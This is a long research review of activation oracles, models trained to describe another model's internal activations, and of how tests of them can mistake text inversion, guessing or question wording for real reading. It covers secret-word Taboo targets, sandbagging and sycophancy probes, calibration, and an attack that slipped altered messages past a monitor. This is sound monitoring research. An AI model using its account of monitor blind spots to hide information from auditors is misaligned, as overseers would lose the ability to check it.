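In the last row, the target contained none of the facts, so a reader that reported only what was in the target would have scored zero. The reader scored as well there as it did with a target that contained the facts, so the 24 per cent in the row above is not evidence of reading either. Some of both scores may come from guessing, because a reader that has learned the ten possible answers will be right at least a tenth of the time by picking one at random. But the list of answers would also have come from the reader rather than the target.

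The activations may have held a little information that the decoder did not use. A linear probe, which has no information about the fantasy world beyond what it learns from the activations, averaged 25 per cent on people who were not in its training data.

The question can also supply the answer. In the New Zealand coin example, Li's group told the LatentQA decoder that the currency "must be" the shekel, and its answer agreed. When they suggested the forint more tentatively, its answer corrected them. An auditor who asks an oracle whether a model is hiding a particular fact likewise risks getting an answer that came from the question.

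### Activation oracles on the same test

Li's group tested readers trained more narrowly than oracles, on models of about eight billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built their own version of the biography test for their oracles, with 100 invented people. They used only shuffled attributes, because shuffling removes the stereotypes but leaves the answers in words the oracle knows. They applied each oracle, unchanged, to a copy of the model that had learned the biographies.

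For the open models, an untrained copy of the model used as a reader answered about 5 per cent of the questions correctly, and the fully trained oracle answered about 14 per cent. Guessing would also score roughly 5 per cent, because many values belong to only three to five of the 100 people. Text inversion can't account for the improvement because the prompt contains only a name, and shuffling has made the name's usual associations useless. A trained oracle might still be better at guessing popular foods and sports. An experimenter could measure this by giving it another person's activations and checking how often its answers were correct for the original person.

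The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. Broad training does not seem to explain this score, since Claude oracles trained on less varied data did about as well. Haiku may have learned the biographies differently, or the score may be due to how the researchers built the oracle. For instance, they retrained all of its weights, while the open-model oracles use a small adapter.

Whether 14 per cent is a poor result depends on how much information about the people the activations contain, which nobody knows. A linear probe would give a rough estimate, but three to five examples of each value are too few to train one. The nearest substitute is the probe of Li and colleagues, which scored 25 per cent on a related dataset. If that were the ceiling here, the oracles would be recovering more than half of the available information. The fine-tuned models answer over 80 per cent of direct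 questions about the people correctly, and by that measure the oracles recover less than a fifth.

The 80 per cent is probably too high a standard. When the experimenters turned the same facts into yes/no questions, such as whether Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey, the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, where 50 is chance. A model that can produce a fact only when the question takes a familiar form may not represent it at all while processing "My name is Maria Silva". However, the Llama and Qwen oracles answered the yes/no questions more accurately than the models they were reading. Karvonen's group suggest that an oracle may extract information that the target model has trouble using.

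### Identical tokens, edited reasoning and censored topics

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the oracles that Karvonen's group had released for Qwen3, looking for situations where nearby text would not help the oracle. In one experiment, they gave the target model pairs of problems that differed in one detail. For example, one problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only the floor area, even though the solution needed both dimensions. The target's reasoning on the two problems often contained the same neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to". The researchers collected 54 of these phrases and gave the oracle activations from the phrase alone.

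The tokens were the same in both cases, but the target had read different text before them. An oracle that used this difference should have answered differently, but the oracle tested gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information in 59 per cent of the cases where the problem was complete.

This is strong evidence that the oracle was not detecting the gap, but weaker evidence that it could not read the activations. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the test for their own benchmark, say that the model in it lacks a key piece of information without recognising this. If the target never noticed the gap, its activations might have been much the same in both cases. A linear probe trained to tell the cases apart would help to show whether the activations contained a difference for the oracle to report.

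In a larger experiment, Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 instances of Qwen3-32B backtracking while solving arithmetic problems, choosing ones where the words just before gave no obvious reason. In one case, the oracle received activations from only the characters "-4006." and had to explain why the model was about to backtrack. About 10 per cent of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. The researchers then removed every case that another language model could answer from the preceding text, and about 5 per cent remained.

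The filter is strict, so the real share of answers that came from the activations could be higher than 5 per cent. An oracle may read a reason from the activations even when a careful reader could also have found it in the text. There was also some evidence that the oracle used more than the tokens it was reading from. A language model got none of 181 cases right when given only those tokens, and 51 when also given the user's prompt, which was still fewer than the oracle.

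To see what the oracle was drawing on, the experimenters took cases it had answered correctly and put a different mistake earlier in the reasoning. This gave the model a different reason to backtrack but left the examined tokens unchanged. In one problem, the original reasoning checked that 17 × 23 = 391 using the difference of two squares, and the edited version checked the last digit. The oracle received activations from ". Wait," in both versions, and its answer correctly changed from algebra to digits.

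However, the phrase "units digit" came right before those characters in the edited version. In all the edited cases where the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it was reading. There were only 15 edited cases, since many edits stopped the model from backtracking or gave it an unrelated reason to do so. But they reveal a gap in any test that relies on identical tokens, because an oracle can give different answers for those tokens by recovering the text that came before them.

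The fourth experiment shows how an oracle can answer from its own stored knowledge. Qwen3 models have learned a good deal about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, but they often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The researchers asked a Qwen3 model about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps in Xinjiang, then asked the oracle what the model was hiding. The oracle's replies contained the kind of information that the model withheld. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it learned the same facts in training.

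When the experimenters ran the oracle without any activations, it sometimes revealed more about Falun Gong and Tiananmen than it had with them. They suspect that oracle training, which includes many questions about hidden instructions, makes the model less likely to refuse. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript also did about as well as the oracle on most of the prompts. The oracle would have given similar answers whatever the target was representing, so its answers can't show that the target represented the censored facts, though it may well have.

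The released oracles also did poorly on two other tests that control for nearby text, one on flattery of the user and one on predicting the result of a sum.

### Evidence of real reading

Some results are hard to explain by either the surrounding text or the oracle's own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model by adding a vector for the concept of a pirate to its activations, at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.15, the model's text was almost unchanged, and a language model that read it found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. By 0.5, the pirate concept was obvious in the text. At 1.0, the model produced only a string of fours, and the oracle returned nothing.

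The text at 0.15 had barely changed, so reconstructing it would not have helped the oracle, and an oracle cannot determine when to mention pirates from stored knowledge about them. But this was a favourable case, because the experimenters had placed the signal directly in the activations and the oracle's training data include system-prompt instructions to act like a pirate. Success here does not imply that an oracle will detect a subtler state that arises on its own.

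The other positive results in the same study are weaker. The oracle picked the right reason for backtracking from four options 66 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for a language model that saw only the tokens in question. With 15 questions, that is a difference of about three answers. The oracle was also much better than a text-only model at naming the previous token (45 per cent against 19.5 per cent), but recovering earlier tokens is text inversion, so this result is as much evidence for the suspicion as against it.

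Running the same text through several target models gives better evidence. Torrielli and colleagues used three copies of a model that differed only in the secret word each had learned to hint at ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave all three the same prompts, none of which contained any of the words, and had an autoencoder's describing model read the activations. At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named that copy's word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent.

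The same text produced three different answers, so the answers can't have come from the text. They can't have come from stored knowledge either, because the describing model was trained only on the original model and had no stored information about which copy it was reading. The experiment shows that a trained reader can detect something that exists only in the target's weights. However, the readers were autoencoders rather than oracles, and fine-tuning a model to focus on one word may leave an unusually strong trace.

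The benchmark of Bauer and colleagues includes a test in which the oracle reads identical tokens taken from different contexts and has to give meaningfully different answers. They report that their revised training significantly improved results on this test. This suggests that training can reduce the insensitivity seen in the swimming-pool experiment, although the backtracking edits showed that an answer that changes with the context may still come from the earlier text.

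### What a fair test needs

Jakkli and colleagues want tests of oracles to routinely include runs with no activations and tasks that text inversion cannot solve. Each comparison below tests for a different alternative explanation.

| What the experimenter changes | What it would mean if the score stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Gives a model the text in place of the activations | The question does not require the activations |
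| Gives the oracle the question and no activations | The oracle can answer from stored knowledge or from the question's wording |
| Gives the oracle activations from a different prompt | The answer does not depend on this prompt |
| Keeps the tokens but changes the earlier text or the target | The oracle uses nothing beyond the tokens |
| Uses a target that lacks the property | The oracle gives this answer by default |

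Details of the set-up can spoil any of these. If a text-only model loses because its answers are too long, or because it had one attempt and its rival had 32, the loss doesn't show that the activations matter. On the plausible biographies, the LatentQA decoder beat the text-only baseline by a wide margin even though it read almost nothing from the activations. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the decoder's brief answers.

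Removing the activations altogether also changes more than one thing, since the oracle has never trained on empty placeholders and may behave oddly for that reason alone. Activations from a different prompt are closer to what it was trained on. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), which does not study oracles, shows how to combine such checks in an experiment that moved activations from one model into another. The researchers first put the receiving model's own activations back into it. Accuracy stayed at 0.088, which showed that the software was not lowering it. Random vectors of the same size brought accuracy to zero, so matching the size was not enough to preserve it. The researchers also shuffled the activations to pair them with the wrong examples. The shuffle paired 13 examples with themselves, so they repeated the test on a subset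 where this could not happen.

Testing an oracle on targets for which the expected answer is wrong matters most when that answer is a common word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports how often an autoencoder's descriptions named each secret word when the target model was hiding a different one. This was rare for most words, but with one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions of targets hiding a different word. Seeing "book" in a description of an unknown model would therefore have given an auditor very little evidence that it was the secret word.

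A fair test should also check whether the activations contain the answer. If a linear probe finds it in the same activations where an oracle fails, the oracle is at fault. If both fail, as they might have in the swimming-pool experiment, the activations may not contain the answer.

### If an oracle only matches a reader of the text

The most demanding text-only baseline is a model with the same training as the oracle. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a copy of the target on the same questions and answers as the oracle, but gave it the text up to the relevant point in place of the activations. This model has an advantage over an ordinary outside reader because it starts as a copy of the target, so it computes much the same activations as it reads.

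It performed about as well as the oracle. Bauer's group ran the comparison only once and say they are too uncertain to present it as strong evidence. In their backtracking test, the oracle could beat a model with the full text, but that model had no special training, so the two results don't conflict.

If further work confirmed that a text-only reader matches oracles across all tasks, oracles would offer no advantage for monitoring. Monitoring is meant to identify behaviour that needs attention, whether the evidence comes from the text or the activations. The text-only reader would flag the same behaviour without recording activations or choosing layers.

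Interpretability researchers ask a different kind of question, such as whether a specific activation contains a piece of information. A researcher who wants to know at which layer a model infers that its user is Irish can give an oracle the activations from each layer in turn and compare the answers. The text-only reader would give the same answer for every layer, because the text doesn't change.

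Bauer's group also make an exception for audits where the target differs from the model the oracle was trained from. A text-only reader built from the original model recomputes that model's activations, which contain nothing a fine-tuned copy learned afterwards. Given the words "My name is Maria Silva", the reader cannot determine which country the copy now infers she comes from.

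## Invented answers, vague answers and the oracle's confidence

An oracle usually gives an answer even when it has found nothing useful in the activations or the surrounding text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* measured how often this happens with patients' names. The researchers turned clinical notes into 250 one-sentence summaries, each stating a patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one finding. They ran the summaries through Llama-3.1-8B, kept only the activation at the last token, and asked several trained readers about each patient.

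| Reader | Right name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% |
| LatentQA decoder | 9% | 90% |
| Two-step reader, before preference training | 0% | 6% |
| Two-step reader, after preference training | 3% | 10% |

The same oracle gave the patient's sex correctly 99 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a model with no information about the patient. The sex was evidently much easier to read from the activation than the name, but the oracle would have answered questions about both equally directly.

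The two-step reader rebuilds the text, and a second model answers from it. If the rebuilt text contains no name, the second model can decline to give one. The two-step reader gave far fewer false names, but it also hardly ever found the true one. It gave fewer false names even before preference training, probably because the two steps are separate.

### Why an oracle answers anyway

Training rewards an oracle for guessing a likely answer rather than refusing, even when the activations don't contain the answer. On a test with news, encyclopedia articles and chat messages, the oracle in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* answered 99.9 per cent of questions about Llama's activations but scored 0.42 out of 1 for correctness.

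An oracle can also build a false answer around the question it is asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and asked one of them about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks. It replied with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names, in which "C4YOURSELF" was "intentionally chosen by users to be 'sticky' in their minds". They find such inventions harder to interpret than the false claims in an autoencoder's descriptions, because an autoencoder receives no question to build on. They also suspect that their simple training recipe, with one narrow set of questions, made the problem worse.

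Some invented answers start from something real. Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle activations from a problem about arranging plates in a circle, some of them identical. The oracle mentioned arrangements of letters, which involve similar mathematics, and then the letters of BANANA, which had nothing to do with the problem. Counting the arrangements of BANANA is a common textbook exercise, so the oracle may have recognised the kind of problem and supplied a familiar example. A user who didn't have the original problem could not have told which part of the reply to trust.

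Other invented answers hardly depend on the activations. In another experiment by Jakkli and colleagues, the target had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out its working, and the oracle had to predict the result before the target gave it. The oracle's answers included 10 and 12 for every problem, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. The researchers caution that the oracle may still have scored the correct number highly among its possible answers, which they did not check.

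### Vague answers

An oracle's answer can also be too vague to be wrong. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle 77 questions about 33 of the target's attempts at problems in geometry, combinatorics, physics, logic and number theory. A language model judged 38 of the replies (49.4 per cent) to be vague or generic. Changing the type or phrasing of the questions did not eliminate the problem.

Suppose an auditor asks why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, and the oracle replies that the model is unsure about a step. That is true at almost any such moment, so the reply would not be counted as false. But it doesn't help the auditor choose between explanations, because the oracle would probably have said the same if the model had misread the question, made an arithmetic mistake or noticed a contradiction.

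Reducing invented answers can make answers vaguer, and reducing vagueness can lead to more invention. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* gives the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, hosted by Carl Reiner. A reader could describe the sentence as "an award ceremony was held", which is safe but nearly useless, or name a host and risk naming the wrong one. A test that penalises only false claims favours the first reply. When Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on better questions, its answers became more specific, and its measured rate of invention initially rose. They attributed the rise to specific claims being easier to identify as false.

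### The wording of the question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10 per cent. In one test, on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), they could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an explanation, so a "yes" may come more from the question than from the activation.

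Too much training on reproducing text can make an oracle ignore the question it is asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained some models to reproduce the text before an activation, then trained them to answer questions. After two or three million examples of the first task, the models tried to reproduce the preceding text on one test instead of answering.

Sensitivity to wording also affects how to read published scores. For each of their tests on models with secrets, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question and used a separate set of prompts to choose the better one. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an auditor who does not know the secret cannot tell which wording works better. The auditor can at least ask the question in several ways and see whether the answer changes.

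### When the default answer is "no"

An oracle can give the wrong answer even when its scores contain useful information. Tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) show how much this matters and how hard it is to compare results from different set-ups.

Jakkli and colleagues tested an oracle on moral dilemmas where Qwen3-32B switched its answer from A to B when the user hinted at a preference, and justified B without mentioning the user. They used ten prompts with the hint and ten without, and asked the oracle questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" At most token positions, the oracle's answers barely distinguished the two sets. With activations from the model's whole reply, the oracle reached an AUC of 0.60. A classifier trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but they tested it on its own training examples, and it could have scored well just by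 learning to tell A from B.

Bauer and colleagues built their own sycophancy test from the same collection of dilemmas and gave the oracle activations from the target's written reasoning. On this test, the original oracle had an accuracy of only 0.50 because of its habit of answering "no", although its AUC was 0.83. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the weak results of Jakkli and colleagues were largely an artefact of this habit.

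That explanation does not fully account for the 0.60, which is already an AUC. A habit of saying "no" lowers an AUC only if the experimenter calculates it from the yes-or-no replies instead of the scores behind them. Other differences may matter as much. Bauer's group worked mainly with the smaller Qwen3-8B and used different activations and questions. The earlier test also had only ten examples of each kind. With so few, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.35 to 0.85 around an AUC of 0.60, which includes both the 0.5 expected from guessing and the later result.

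If 0.83 is the better estimate, the oracle can rank conversations by how sycophantic they are, but a user still needs a cutoff score to classify them. Finding the right cutoff takes labelled examples, and the right cutoff may change with the wording of the question. Bauer and colleagues report that wording affects AUC much less than it affects accuracy, so rewording seems to shift all the scores up or down together more than it changes their order.

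### Measuring an oracle's confidence

Invented answers would do less harm if they came with low confidence. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compared five ways of obtaining such a score, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters and models that each hid one of 20 secret words. Each method was tested on 6,000 queries per oracle.

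The simplest method is to ask the oracle how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time and was right 21.7 per cent of the time. The gap between those figures, about 0.78, is its calibration error. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right.

The other methods don't use what the oracle writes about itself. One uses the probability the oracle gave to the words of its answer. Another offers five labels from "very low" to "very high" and uses the probability of "very high". A third asks the same question 20 times and counts how often the most common answer appears. The last scores each of the 20 candidate words and picks the highest, instead of letting the oracle write freely. The table shows the range across the four oracles. AUC here measures how well the confidence score separates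 right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence score | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement over 20 answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Scores of the 20 candidates | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

Scoring the candidates also raised accuracy, from between 22 and 43 per cent when the oracles wrote freely to between 53 and 65 per cent when they chose from the list. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. Instead, the oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often copying a word from the question, or wrote nothing.

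Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.30, "moon" 0.20 and every other word less. It writes "secret". If the choice is limited to 20 candidate words that include "moon" but not "secret", "moon" scores highest. The oracle's written answer can therefore leave out information that its scores contain. When all 20 free answers missed the secret word, scoring the candidates still found it about a quarter of the time.

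This method works only if the auditor has a list that includes the right answer. It always picks something from the list, so it would give a secret word even for a model that had none, though perhaps with low confidence. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list and must rely on the probability of the answer or on agreement between repeated answers. Both measures rank right answers above wrong ones more often than chance on all four oracles, which helps the auditor decide what to check first.

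With labelled examples, a researcher can correct a badly calibrated score by fitting a curve that converts it into a probability, but the correction may not carry over to new secrets. On Qwen3-8B, one such correction reduced the calibration error of the answer's probability from 0.26 to 0.02 when the training and test examples shared the same secret words. When the researchers fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the error fell only from 0.17 to 0.13. All 20 were common English words hidden in the same way, so a correction fitted on them may be even less useful for answers about a model's motives.

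### Agreement between repeated answers

Bauer and colleagues filtered the oracle's answers by agreement. They asked it for the secret word ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Without the filter, 46.6 per cent of answers were correct. The filter kept answers for 19.4 per cent of the items, and 94.3 per cent of those answers were correct.

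Out of 1,000 items, an unfiltered oracle gets about 466 right and 534 wrong. The filter keeps 194 answers, of which about 183 are right and 11 wrong. It removes nearly all the errors, but about 283 of the 806 answers it rejects, roughly one in three, are correct. An auditor should therefore treat a rejected answer as unresolved rather than false.

The filter works well when wrong answers vary. If the oracle gives a particular wrong word on 20 per cent of attempts, the chance of getting that word at least eight times out of ten is less than one in 10,000. A right answer given on 90 per cent of attempts passes 93 per cent of the time. But the filter tests only consistency, so a wrong answer that the oracle gives on 95 per cent of attempts passes 99 per cent of the time.

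Repeated answers come from the same oracle reading the same activations, so whatever makes one answer wrong can affect the others too. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and confidently, so agreement between its answers is weaker evidence than agreement with a good outside source. The decoder that assigned invented people the nationality suggested by their names would probably have done so on most attempts. An oracle that always predicts 10 could pass the filter on every arithmetic problem. The filter also favours vague answers, because ten attempts are more likely to agree on "finance" than on a particular fraud.

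The filter may also favour secrets that are easy to read. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the oracle for Gemma-2-9B found the word "jump" 63 per cent of the time but never found "wave" or "song", even when the researchers took the most common of 20 answers. If mostly easy secrets pass the filter, the 94.3 per cent figure is weak evidence of how the oracle would do on hard ones.

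The meaning of a given level of agreement depends on temperature, which controls how random each answer is. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.75 for the Gemma-2-9B oracle reduced its calibration error from 0.61 to 0.04 but barely changed its accuracy. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across oracles. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature, and 1.0 was the safest choice when none were available. An auditor who uses the eight-out-of-ten rule with another oracle or temperature should not expect the same precision.

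### Returning several possible answers

A reader could also express uncertainty by returning every answer it cannot rule out. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a small network that does this. It reads models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written steps, and it scores a list of candidate answers without writing any text. In one task, it had to pick the model's eventual answer from four options without seeing the problem.

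The method sets its cutoff with a batch of cases whose answers are known. For each case, the researchers subtract the probability the network gave to the right answer from 1, so a higher score means a worse prediction. With 99 cases and a target of 90 per cent, they take the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the method returns every candidate with a probability of at least 0.2. Given probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, it returns the first two. When the probabilities are nearly even, it may return all four, which amounts to giving no answer.

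In the test on a version of GPT-2, the set contained the right answer 91.6 per cent of the time and had 1.49 members on average. The 90 per cent target is guaranteed only as an average over many cases, not for each answer, and only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. When Wang and colleagues changed the source model, the set of problems or the stage of reasoning, the rate at which the sets contained the right answer stayed within five percentage points of the target in all 32 settings, although the theory does not guarantee this.

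Deliberate interference is a more serious problem. A reader that is well calibrated on ordinary cases can still fail when someone designs the activations to fool it. Wang and colleagues used the same network to check messages that one model sends to another as internal vectors, with an alarm set to go off on 5 per cent of honest messages. The alarm caught 93.1 per cent of simple substitutions. They then simulated an attacker who knew the whole system and could change a message by 1 per cent of its size. In about 70 per cent of cases, the receiving model gave the attacker's chosen answer and the alarm did not go off.

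This approach also needs a list of candidates. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes a counterpart for free text that splits a draft into separate claims, estimates how uncertain each one is, and removes the least reliable. Applied to an oracle, it might keep "the user is European" and drop "the user is Irish". The answer would then be vaguer because the evidence was weak, not because the oracle answers vaguely by default. The guarantee again holds only on average, and the method needs examples in which the correct claims are known.

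### What better training achieved

Bauer and colleagues tried to improve the oracle and built AObench, a set of 11 tests, to measure progress. In some tests, the oracle must give a definite fact, such as a secret word, a number in an equation, or the answer the target model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. In others, a language model judges whether the oracle's description is specific or obviously wrong. One test checks whether the oracle identifies the right subject, because the original oracle sometimes made mistakes like confusing ice cubes with hen houses.

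Their full recipe raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The largest single gain came from the new questions about the target's reasoning. The researchers also took the text for the task of predicting nearby words from the target's reasoning instead of web pages. An oracle can often continue a web page from the preceding words alone, but text that the target is writing should depend more on the target's computation. This change by itself raised the score to 0.274. The two gains may overlap, because the new questions also come from the target's reasoning.

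The evidence on giving the oracle activations from several layers at once is mixed. The full paper reports a gain, but in the abstract for a 2026 conference workshop, Bauer and colleagues describe their results as negative, with no substantial improvement on the tests. Doubling the strength of the injected activations made little difference overall but raised the hallucination score (higher is better) from 79 to 85 per cent.

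After the early setback from more specific answers, the hallucination score, where higher is better, rose steadily from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. It is unclear whether 68.8 per cent was the original oracle's score or the low point after the new questions, in which case the gain over the original would be smaller. The score is an average of four tests, including whether the oracle notices missing information and whether it can predict a hidden number, so 84.6 per cent does not mean that 15.4 per cent of answers contain inventions. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, still much closer to chance than to a perfect result. Bauer's group call the gains in capability marginal and say the new oracle still invents things frequently, though they find it considerably more pleasant to use.

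The researchers also tried to train the faults out directly. In preference training, a judge compares pairs of answers and the oracle learns to produce answers like the ones the judge prefers. The results were unstable, and the oracle often ended up giving nearly the same answer every time. In reinforcement learning, the judge scored each answer on whether it was specific, useful and not clearly wrong, whether it followed the instructions, and whether it changed when the activations came from a different context. This training raised the oracle's scores on some tests and lowered them on others.

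Bauer and colleagues blame the judge, a language model that could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones even with detailed instructions. Preference training worked better in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, where it raised the two-step reader's score on Llama from 0.46 to 0.61. There the judge could compare each rebuilt text with the original, and a simple rule could check whether the names and numbers matched. Even so, the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from under 1 per cent to 28 per cent. The comparison also rewards recovering the text rather than explaining what the model was doing with it. When an oracle explains why a model is about to change its mind, the judge has no original explanation to compare it with.

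## When an oracle holds a concept but does not report it

An oracle can leave a concept out of its answer even when the activations it reads contain that concept. An auditor might try to prevent this by training a new oracle on the suspect model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested this on models with secret words, and each oracle became especially bad at naming the word hidden by the model it had trained on.

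### Five secret words and three kinds of oracle

The researchers, Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva, fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B as targets, each trained to play Taboo with one of five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Cooperative targets give clues without saying their word. Strict targets also learned to refuse attempts to extract the word, and they refused over 90 per cent of direct demands. For each word, the researchers trained both kinds of target twice, once on the game alone and once on an equal mixture of the game and ordinary conversation.

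All the oracles trained on the same questions and answers, and only the model that supplied the activations differed. The base oracle learned from the original Qwen3-8B, and each of the others learned from one Taboo target. An oracle that learned from a "leaf" target is a same-word oracle when it reads a "leaf" target and an other-word oracle when it reads a "moon" target.

In each test, the oracle received activations from the target's reply and had to name the secret word. The table shows how often it gave the exact word, averaged over the five words, for cooperative targets trained only on the game.

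| What the target was doing | Base oracle | Other-word oracles | Same-word oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Thinking of the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand" | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the study's main result. When a judge also accepted close associates, such as "tree" for "leaf", the three figures rose to 99, 86 and 51 per cent. According to a caption in the paper, the main result is an average over all the situations, but the numbers match the paper's detailed results for hints only. Averaging the first four rows instead gives 80, 44 and 18 per cent, which leaves the oracles in the same order.

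Training on a Taboo target evidently did some general damage, because the other-word oracles also did worse than the base oracle. With the neutral replies, the other-word oracles lost nearly all their ability, so the same-word oracles could hardly do worse. In the first three situations, however, the same-word oracles scored 31 to 36 points below the other-word ones.

### A blind spot that follows the word

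General damage to the oracle cannot explain that further drop, because it would have lowered the oracle's score on every word. The difficulty of the word does not fully explain it either. "Leaf" was the hardest of the five words, but oracles trained on the other words' targets still named it from hints 31 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the oracle trained on the "leaf" target.

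For all five words, the same-word oracle scored lower than all four other-word oracles in each of the first three situations. Of the 120 ways to match five oracles to five words, only one pairs each word with the oracle that reads it worst, and in that pairing each oracle had trained on the word it was paired with.

Bersia and Gaintseva then built a target that hid both "leaf" and "moon" and had the existing oracles read it. The table gives the average probability each oracle assigned to each word when the target was giving hints.

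| Oracle | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on the "leaf" target | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on the "moon" target | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Compared with the base oracle, the "leaf" oracle lost more than four fifths of its probability for "leaf" but only a quarter for "moon". The "moon" oracle lost more than half of its probability for "moon" and none for "leaf". The probabilities for both words come from the same activations, so an unreadable target cannot explain these losses. The paper incorrectly states that the "moon" oracle rated "leaf" above "moon". Its figures show that all three oracles gave "moon" a higher probability than "leaf", and the blind spots appear only in comparison with the base oracle.

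### Is the word still inside the oracle?

A same-word oracle might fail either because it never extracts the word from the activations or because it extracts the word but does not report it. The researchers used three methods to look for the word inside the oracle.

The researchers first trained linear probes on the oracle's own internal vectors to tell which of the five words the target was hiding. At layer 33 of 36 in the "leaf" oracle, the probe was right 93 per cent of the time on hints, compared with 94.3 per cent for the base oracle and 20 per cent for guessing. The "leaf" oracle's internal vectors therefore still distinguished the five kinds of target.

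The probe may have succeeded without detecting the concept of a leaf. It used vectors averaged over the tokens of the oracle's answer. If the oracle regularly wrote "tree" when it read a "leaf" target, the probe could learn to predict "leaf" from "tree" without finding any other trace of "leaf". Consistent with this, the probe was most accurate (98 per cent) at layer 4, where a vector still depends heavily on the token at its own position.

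The probe may also have learned to recognise individual models. Its training and test data included examples from the same ten targets, and fine-tuning can leave a recognisable mark unrelated to the secret. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem with similar probes that they trained on the targets' activations. Those probes were at least 98 per cent accurate even when the target was answering an unrelated question and no oracle could name the word. Probes trained on one version of the targets also worked on other versions, which suggests that they detected more than the mark of a single model. However, versions with the same word shared much of their training text.

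The second test used the logit lens. In the base oracle's late layers, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 among about 152,000 tokens when the oracle read hints from "leaf" targets. Its median rank was 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle and between 15 and 367 in the four other-word oracles. The gap between same-word and base oracles was small in the early layers and grew sharply in the later ones. This fits the researchers' view that the oracle picks up the word and then suppresses it before the output.

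The logit lens can detect only information that already points towards a particular output token. Early layers may hold the word in another form in both oracles, so the small early gap doesn't prove that the two were equally good at extracting it. A poor rank also doesn't prove that a word is absent. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a digest of recent research, describes another lens that found "reward" and "bias", which the logit lens missed, in a model trained to have a hidden objective.

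A signal can also fade in late layers without any oracle training. *Latent Introspection* (2026) studied whether language models can detect that someone has injected a concept into their activations. The logit lens again showed a signal that emerged in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the final ones. The paper suggests, but does not test, that later training may discourage models from reporting injections, that such reports may be rare in ordinary text, or that the question may be too unfamiliar.

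In the third test, the researchers switched off the oracle's adapter six layers at a time. With the adapter off in layers 18 to 23, the same-word oracles' average probability for the right word rose from 0.23 to 0.47, compared with 0.67 for the base oracle. Switching it off in layers 12 to 17 also helped with every word, while switching it off in the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero.

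This is the best evidence that changes made during training cause part of the failure, because it shows what happens without them. It doesn't show that those layers contain a blind spot for one particular word, because the researchers tested each oracle only on its own word, using 20 hints. Switching off the middle layers might have undone some of the general damage and so improved the oracle's reading of every word. To rule this out, they would need to repeat the test with the "leaf" oracle reading a "moon" target.

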